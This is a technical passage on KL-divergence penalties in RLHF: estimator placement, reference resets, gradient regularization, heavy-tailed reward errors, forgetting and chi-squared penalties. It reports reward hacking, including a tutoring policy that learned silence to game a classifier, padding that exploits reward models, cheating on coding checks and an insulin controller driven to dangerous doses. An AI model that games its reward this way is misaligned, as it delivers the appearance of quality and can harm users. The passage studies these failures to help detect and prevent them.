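If the proxy reward falls in a run with an adaptive penalty, the developer should check β and the size of the penalty before looking for a fault in the reward model. The fall isn't a sign of overoptimization, because the proxy reward keeps rising when a policy is overoptimized.

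The evidence comes from only one seed of a very small model, and Zhu and colleagues were proposing a rival algorithm. In their three-seed comparisons, PPO became more stable as models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled KL slightly better than their own method. They also saw instability without the controller.

### Why a correct KL estimate can give the wrong gradient

A developer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward score, where the training software treats the KL estimate as a plain number, or add it to the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate. RLHF with PPO traditionally uses the k1 estimate in the reward, while GRPO uses k3 in the loss.

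Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show why the placement matters. Let k be an estimate of the KL from one response. The gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The ∇k term accounts for how the estimate changes for a fixed response, and the other term accounts for changes in how often the policy writes that response. A penalty in the loss includes only the ∇k term, because the software can't differentiate through random sampling. A penalty in the reward includes only the other term.

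For k1, which is the log-ratio ℓ, ∇k is the gradient of log π, which averages to zero. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient of the KL, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the value of β.

k2 is ℓ²/2, so ∇k is ℓ times the gradient of log π. Putting k1 in the reward gives the same gradient, so k2 in the loss is correct even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. However, the code has to square the log-ratio of the whole response. If it squares each token's log-ratio and adds up the results, the gradient leaves out how each token affects the KL of later tokens.

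When k3 is used in the loss, its average gradient at each token is the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, D_KL(original || current), although the preceding tokens are still sampled from the current policy. Using k3 in the reward also gives the wrong gradient, and the error is more harmful.

The table compares the average push each penalty gives to each token's logit in the film example, for β = 1. Training had raised the probability of "great" from 0.5 to 0.7, so a working penalty should push it down.

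| Penalty | great | fine | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.200 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

Using k3 as the penalty in the reward pushes the policy further from the original model. The value of k3 is largest for "dull", the token whose probability fell by half, so the penalty makes "dull" even rarer. This happens even though k3 averages to the true KL.

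Putting k3 in the loss gives nearly the right push in this example, but the push can be far off when the policy has changed more. If the original model chose a token one time in 10,000 and the policy now chooses it one time in ten, the correct push on the token's logit is −0.63, but k3 in the loss gives only −0.10. If the two probabilities are swapped, the correct push is +0.0007, but k3 in the loss gives +0.10. Compared with the correct penalty, k3 in the loss does less to stop the policy from gaining new behavior and more to stop it from losing old behavior, which is the opposite of what suits RLHF.

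All these results require samples from the current policy. When a system makes several updates on one batch, or generates responses with old weights, even k1 in the reward gives a biased gradient.

### Training with each version of the penalty

Shah and colleagues tested the four placements of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with fresh samples and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They didn't test k2.

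With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every β except 0.1, and the Qwen model was unstable at some values. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as the theory predicts.

Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher, by these relative amounts:

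| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. The advantage is consistent, but its cause is less certain. The two penalties were compared at the same β, not the same KL, and they restrain the policy differently. Scores fell as β rose, so a penalty that restrained the policy less could have scored higher for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues also measured the policies' entropy and their KL in the opposite direction, and concluded that neither directly explained the gap.

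Another test supports the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so it should fix the problem with k3. In 150-step Qwen runs at β = 0.1, k3 in both places beat k3 in the loss alone and scored highest of all on the science tests.

The penalty also helped with old samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game while generation lagged 5, 10 or 20 updates behind training. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it with a β of only 0.005.

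These experiments used programs to check answers, so they don't show which version best keeps a policy from exploiting a learned reward model. For RLHF, k1 in the reward is still the sensible default, because its gradient is correct on fresh samples and training with it was stable. A setting called "KL coefficient" can control any of these penalties, so it's worth checking the code to see where the penalty is applied.

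### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

A correctly coded penalty can limit drift, but it may not improve true quality at a given KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward, which stood in for true quality, depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have done.

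The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This makes sense because a penalty discourages changes that add KL without adding reward, which raises ρ. But it did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the gap between the two scores grew. For this reason, the paper used no penalty in its other experiments.

If this holds generally, the choice between a penalty and a budget is mostly practical. An unpenalized run reaches a given KL in fewer steps, but someone has to stop it. A penalized run can level off on its own, although its proxy reward will overstate its quality more.

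According to the paper, the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and the experiments mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's implicit penalty on moving away from a recent policy also seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, for reasons that remained unclear. This suggests that the path a policy takes can matter as well as how far it moves.

### Resetting the reference model

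The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues used in their summarization runs give stronger evidence that the path matters. They copied the current policy into the reference model every 200 gradient steps, so the penalty measured drift from the latest copy.

Resets also helped two models besides the 1-billion-parameter Pythia described earlier. The win rate against reference summaries rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen didn't improve.

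For the smaller Pythia model, no value of β with a fixed reference matched the results of resetting the reference at the same KL from the *original* model.

This is surprising because, in theory, resetting is equivalent to weakening β. If each round of training reaches its optimum, round k multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

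A single run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k has the same optimum as k rounds at β with the reference reset between rounds. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match one long run at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues compared those two settings. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at about the point where they should have matched, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i. This did better than a constant β but worse than resetting.

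Their explanation is that the policy reaches the same optimum by a different route. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the policy settled into the kind of flat region described earlier, and the proxy's predictions improved. The next round's penalty held the policy near that region, which a weaker penalty toward the original model would not do.

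Longer rounds gave more gold reward at a given KL. This fits the account, since the gradient kept shrinking after the reward had leveled off. Rounds of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use. The explanation is plausible, but the measurements show only that flatness and accuracy changed together, not that one caused the other.

The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because these runs put the KL penalty in the loss, the placement that did worse in the mathematics experiments. The runs with resets used the same placement, so it can't easily explain their advantage over the baseline. But nobody has shown that resets would beat a baseline with the k1 penalty in the reward by as much.

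### Regularizing the gradient directly

If flat regions are what matter, gradient regularization can favor them without a reference model. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective, which penalizes the policy where a small change in its weights would change the reward a lot.

Computing this exactly would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it:

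1. Compute the gradient on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights a very small distance along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses.
4. Subtract the first gradient from the second and divide by the size of the move. This shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller.
5. Restore the weights and make an update that combines the original gradient with this correction.

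The extra work raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The methods were compared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the preference data and judged the results. The table gives the Qwen 2.5 models' win rates against reference responses.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
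| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, without any KL penalty. Resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty at two of the three sizes, so their success on Reddit summaries doesn't carry over to every task.

The differences at the two smaller sizes are also small compared with the variation between runs. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline, including the reward model, with three seeds, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Gradient regularization beat the penalty with every seed, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model.

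The theory behind the method assumes a continuous space of responses, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a flat region can still be wrong. For example, a reward model might give high scores to every long, polite answer, regardless of wording. Gradient regularization wouldn't steer the policy away from such answers, and the small gradient would make the run look healthy.

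### Keeping two KL figures after a reset

Gradient regularization doesn't limit KL, and resets make the logged KL misleading. Each reset makes the reference identical to the current policy, so the logged KL drops to zero although the policy hasn't moved back toward the original model. Over several rounds, the plot shows a sawtooth pattern, while the KL from the original model may be rising the whole time.

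For example, if five rounds each end at 4 nats from their own reference, the logged KL never exceeds 4 nats. The KL from the original model could be 20 nats if the rounds moved the model in perpendicular directions, or 100 nats if they all moved it in the same direction.

A developer who uses resets should therefore record both figures under different names. The KL from the current reference shows how large the penalty is. The KL from the original model, measured on saved checkpoints, shows the total drift and is the one to compare with the budget.

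Resets also interfere with an adaptive controller. After each reset, the controller receives a KL near zero and starts lowering β, although total drift hasn't fallen. Keeping β fixed avoids this, but even a strong penalty then limits total drift less than it would without resets. With a Gaussian reward, the KL of the optimal policy is proportional to 1/β², so five rounds at the same β allow 25 times the KL of one round.

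The KL budget needs a new pilot run with the same reset schedule. Resets can change the true reward at a given KL, so the true reward may peak at a different KL than it did with a fixed reference.

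## What the KL figure does not show

A run can stay within its KL budget and still learn something harmful, or go far over budget without getting worse. KL depends on how unlikely a change was under the original model, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

Suppose the original model shows some behavior in a fraction p of its responses, and training produces a policy that always shows it but otherwise writes as before. Each response that shows the behavior becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL is log(1/p). If the original model showed the behavior one time in 100, the KL is 4.6 nats, whether the behavior is thanking the user or explaining how to commit a crime. A KL of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior that appeared once in 22,000 responses appear in every response, and 20 nats is enough for one that appeared once in 485 million.

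### Large changes on rare prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a severe change. If a policy drifts by 20 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and not at all on the others, the mean KL is 0.02 nats. In a run whose overall KL is 8 nats, the standard error from 1,000 responses is about 0.13 nats, so an extra 0.02 nats would be too small to detect. A random test set of 500 prompts also has a 61% chance of containing no affected prompts.

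Reporting KL separately for each group of prompts helps when the affected prompts have something in common. Suppose they are all questions about medication, which make up 1% of the prompts, and one in ten of these questions is affected. The same drift then adds 2 nats to the mean for medication questions. Developers should sample a fixed number of prompts from each sensitive group, because a sample that follows normal usage will contain too few of those prompts.

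A high percentile can reveal affected prompts that don't fit any group, but it requires several responses per prompt. At a KL of 8 nats, the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 4, so about one ordinary response in 740 will reach 20 nats by chance. That is slightly more often than an affected prompt appears. A practical solution is to sample ten new responses to each of the 20 or so prompts with the highest log-ratios. The average for an ordinary prompt then has a standard error of 1.3 nats, so a prompt with a true KL of 20 nats stands out. The 99th percentile would still miss a problem that affects one prompt in 1,000, so the report should also list the prompts with the highest values individually.

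### Changes concentrated in the first few tokens

Breaking KL down by token position shows whether a policy changes its wording throughout a response or switches to a different kind of response at the start. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how little KL such a switch can require. The researchers used PPO to train a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the original model. The policy network's design capped KL over the whole 256-token conversation at a fixed limit.

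With a limit of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After several silent turns, the original model also assigned a high probability to silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy moved partway toward the same behavior. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

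Averaged over the transcript, 20 nats is 0.08 nats per token, which looks like a slight change in wording. The average is even smaller in longer conversations, but under the 20-nat limit, the share of silent turns rose with length. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the KL per token. Plotting the total by position would also have shown the early switch. The experiment used few runs and a crude reward, but the mechanism is general because a language model tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context.

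### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The silent teacher needed several nats of KL divergence to exploit its reward, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions a policy can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

Their theorem treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and it applies when the error makes the reward heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed reward exceeds a large value x with a probability that shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Extreme scores are then rare, but much less rare than under a Gaussian. The policy is constructed as follows:

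1. Choose a very high reward T and a desired gain c.
2. Find all the responses that score above T, and multiply their probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to c/T.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other responses slightly, so that the total is 1.

The policy now gets a reward above T in a fraction c/T of its responses, so its average rises by about c or more. If q(T) is the probability that the original model scores above T, the KL is at most about

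$$\frac{c}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{q(T)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, log(1/q(T)) grows more slowly than T, so the KL approaches zero as T increases. The gain doesn't shrink, and c can be as large as one likes.

For example, suppose the original model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. With c = 10, the construction gives these results:

| T | Original probability of a reward above T | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
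|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

If the original probability were e^(−x) instead, the gain would be 10 points and the KL would stay near 10 nats at every T. With a Gaussian reward, the KL would grow without limit as T increased. The ceiling of σ√(2·KL) on the gain therefore protects against this kind of policy only when extreme rewards are rare enough.

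The policy in the second row writes exactly like the original model 99.99% of the time, so its average true quality barely changes in either direction, although one response in 10,000 might be terrible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average can't change much at a small KL.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it samples, and no run will sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A more realistic danger is a run held at a fixed KL by a cap or an adaptive penalty. Once the policy exploits an error in the reward model, it can gain more reward by making the exploit more extreme than by writing better responses. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would then probably end up no higher than the original model's, but they don't prove this.

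### What real reward models' tails look like

To find out whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, the researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian in most of these tests, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier could have come from a heavy tail.

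Sampling can't reveal much about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed for adversarial attacks. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the Llama model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. If the reward were Gaussian, the best policy with the same KL would raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

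This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the problem, but a better search could still find sequences that are both more probable and higher-scoring. The result also might not hold for other reward models. A light-tailed reward suggests that its errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make a reward model safe, either. The researchers prove that such errors let true quality rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the errors are independent of true quality. In one of their examples, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average quality, and is zero for all others. Selecting for higher and higher scores then mostly finds mediocre responses with large errors. The paper says average true quality returns to zero in the limit. It actually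 approaches one point, but either way it stops rising. This dependence between error and quality probably explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

Clipping the reward prevents the unlimited gains in the theorem. It does little harm when the reward predicts human preferences, because a response that leads by five points already has a 99.3% chance of being preferred. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can do harm when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, such as the profit from trading stocks. Developers should also log the highest individual rewards in each training batch, because a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing an exploit that appears once in 10,000, and training may generate millions of responses.

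### Large KL without harm

Gao and colleagues note that a policy's KL can increase without any effect on the reward. Suppose the original model ended one response in 1,000 with an offer of further help, and the policy now ends every response with one. This harmless habit adds 6.9 nats. Three independent habits of this kind add about 21 nats, which exceeds the 20-nat limit that de Langis and colleagues used, even if the policy's answers are otherwise identical to the original model's.

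A developer can measure how much KL a visible habit accounts for. The chain rule that splits KL by token also splits it by any feature of the response:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{feature}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{response, given the feature}).$$

The part of the KL due to a feature depends only on how often each model produces that feature. If the original model used bullet points in 10% of its answers and the policy uses them in 60%, that change accounts for 0.75 nats. If the total KL is 12 nats, over 11 nats come from other changes, such as changes in what the policy writes within answers that have bullet points and within answers that don't.

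The same calculation works for length. Suppose the original model's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, and the policy's average 250 with the same spread. If both distributions are roughly normal, the change in length accounts for only 0.5 nats. The policy could make this change with no more KL than that by giving the original model's longer answers more often. If the measured KL is much higher, the policy is probably lengthening its answers with text that the original model would rarely write.

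A change in style or length may still be harmful, since padding can exploit the reward model. To check, a developer can remove the stylistic habit or padding from a sample of responses and ask people to compare the two versions. If they have no preference, the change is probably harmless, and it makes sense to subtract its KL before judging the rest. Without that subtraction, a harmless habit that adds 21 nats, such as ending responses politely, could hide a 2-nat change that matters.

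### Training with checkable rewards

Long reasoning can push KL much higher than any of these habits do. If a policy drifts by only 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution has a KL of 100 nats. A KL limit designed for chat responses would stop the run almost immediately.

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the KL penalty for this reason. It argues that ordinary RLHF is meant to align a model while keeping it close to its starting point. A model learning to reason at length can move far from that point, so the paper considers the restriction unnecessary. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. Responses were limited to 20,480 tokens. Training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a competition test from near zero to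 50%.

*DAPO* shows that training can succeed without the KL penalty, but not that removing it helped. The paper lists the gain from each of its other techniques, such as filtering out prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, but gives no figure for dropping the penalty. *DAPO* also kept PPO's clipping, which limits the change from a recent policy.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning experiments, and Lambert lists Kimi K2 and K3 among recipes with no reference model. But Shah and colleagues found that a very small penalty stabilized training on outdated samples.

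A checkable reward doesn't necessarily require a large KL. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that always succeed, the one with the smallest KL from the original model is the original model restricted to its successful responses. For a problem the original model solves one time in 1,000, that policy has a KL of 6.9 nats. A run that reaches 100 nats on such problems has moved much further than success alone requires. The extra KL may be useful, since a network can't simply discard its failed attempts and may need new ways of reasoning to succeed reliably. But some of it may come from changes unrelated to solving problems.

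KL is worth measuring even when it no longer limits training. Replacing a learned reward model with a checking program removes the reward model's errors, but the program can have errors of its own. *DAPO* converted answers to integers to make them easier to check, and Deng and colleagues studied policies that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The program also does not measure skills outside the training task.

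KL is most informative when measured on prompts unlike those in training. If a model is trained on mathematics problems, a rise from 20 to 100 nats on those problems may be what the developer wanted. If the KL on ordinary chat prompts rises from 1 to 8 nats at the same time, training is also changing behavior that the reward did not measure. That is a reason to evaluate chat and safety, but not to halt training automatically.

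### How well KL predicts forgetting

A developer who drops the KL limit might still hope to use KL to predict whether a model will lose old skills. The best-known evidence for this is in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.), which measured D_KL(original || current), the opposite of the usual RLHF direction, on prompts from the *new* task. Using these prompts is practical because they are always available, while nobody can list every old skill of a large model.

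Their most controlled test used a small network trained on two tasks, telling odd digits from even ones and classifying pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digit task alone and measured how much accuracy the network lost on the clothing task. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| D_KL(original \|\| current) | 0.96 |
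| D_KL(current \|\| original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The KL that RLHF developers already log did almost as well as the opposite direction, D_KL(original || current), at least in this small network. The R² of 0.71 for language models is for the opposite direction. Those experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested its old skills on six public benchmarks.

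Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but something about it other than KL could have protected old skills. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment using supervised labels for the digit task that were correct but as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that KL isn't just a side effect of the training method. However, the researchers couldn't explain why a larger KL on a new task harms performance on old ones.

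KL on the old task has a clearer connection to forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the original model's predicted probabilities match the true ones on an old task's data, the rise in prediction loss on that data equals D_KL(original || current), measured on the same data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a general inequality to bound the fall in reward on an old task. For a score between 0 and 1, this kind of argument limits the fall in the average to √(KL/2), where the KL is for whole responses to the old task's prompts. At 0.02 nats the average score can fall by at most 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats or more the bound is at least 100 points and guarantees nothing.

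It is less clear whether KL on new-task prompts is a good substitute. *Retaining by Doing* found only a moderate correlation, and later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching new facts to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, methods with a higher KL caused more forgetting, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation came from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. These results are a reason for doubt, but they can't overturn the original finding.

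*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct conflict. Its reinforcement learning model retained more old skills than its supervised model despite having a larger KL from the original. The reinforcement learning model also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that preserving these internal circuits may matter more than keeping outputs close to the original's. But the study doesn't directly test the claim in *RL's Razor*, because it measured KL on the old-skill benchmarks instead of the new task and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model. It also used only one 3-billion-parameter model.

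*CRAFT* (2026) found that forgetting fell as KL rose across 11 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.65. Its method gives high-KL tasks less weight when merging them into the shared model, so the final model contains less of their changes. The KL before merging is therefore a poor measure of how far the final model moved.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL and forgetting in a proof, but only for policies that do equally well on the new task. That limit is sensible, since a higher KL might simply mean that one policy has learned more. KL on new-task prompts is a reasonable early warning of forgetting, but testing a few important old skills directly is more reliable.

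### Chi-squared divergence

A different divergence could be more sensitive to the rare, extreme changes that KL hides. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which for single responses is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. If a response becomes a million times as likely, its log-ratio is 13.8, but chi-squared uses the full million. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising T from 1,000 to 10 million lowers the KL from 0.15 to 0.00003 nats but raises chi-squared from 100,000 to a billion. The gain in reward is also at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the original model's rewards, as long as that standard deviation is finite. A small chi-squared therefore rules out the policies in the theorem.

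Laidlaw and colleagues use it to prove a guarantee about true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the original model's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If r is 0.8, true reward must rise whenever the proxy gain exceeds 0.6·√χ². No policy can have a proxy gain above √χ², so the guarantee applies only to runs that achieve more than 60% of the largest possible proxy gain.

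The formula guarantees an improvement only while the policy stays close to the original. For the best possible policy with a Gaussian reward, chi-squared is e^(2·KL) − 1, so with r = 0.8 the guarantee ends at about 0.9 nats. At 8 nats, chi-squared is about 9 million, and the formula subtracts roughly 1,800 standard deviations from a proxy gain of 4. Chi-squared is also hard to measure on whole responses, because a few samples with enormous ratios dominate the average.

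It may still work well as a penalty. In an RLHF experiment, a smaller reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each method, the median true reward over five seeds was:

| Method | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

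Either penalty prevented the collapse in true reward. Chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so its clearer benefit is that its results varied less.

For systems that take many steps, whether the penalty compares individual actions or the situations they lead to can matter more than the choice of divergence. A simulated insulin controller in the same study had a proxy reward that favored saving money. Penalizing changes in its individual doses left patients slightly worse off than under the original policy, whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared. Slightly smaller doses, repeated many times, led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often patients reached each glucose level greatly improved the results with both divergences. A chatbot that gives a single reply doesn't have this problem, because the reply is the whole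 outcome. But an agent that uses tools over many turns could make small changes at each step and end up in situations the original model almost never reached.

### Distance from a learned imitator

Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't help if the original model is a poor guide to acceptable behavior. Cohen and colleagues point out that a language model only imitates the people who wrote its training text. Staying close to the original model therefore doesn't guarantee behaving like those people.

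Suppose no teacher would ever answer an upset student with repeated silence, but the model gives this behavior a probability of one in 22,000 because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. A policy that is always silent then has a KL of 10 nats from the model and an infinite KL from real teachers. The model can still be a good imitator by its training objective, since giving a small probability to something teachers never do hardly affects its predictions of what they do.

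Cohen and colleagues argue that this gets worse in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor has to give some probability to many outcomes. They prove that after an event that has never happened before, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward while its KL from an idealized predictor depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. The proof uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program and can't be run on a real computer. The silent teacher supports part of the argument, because the policy found a simple behavior to which the model still gave some probability. The experiment doesn't show that policies with near-maximum reward are generally simple.

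The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of human behavior that remains plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and any policy that might take the action has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

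If the true model of human behavior is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its KL from real people, so a KL budget would also limit the policy's distance from real people. However, the system sometimes has to stop and ask, and it may never learn useful behavior that no human would show. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might leave out the same possibility.
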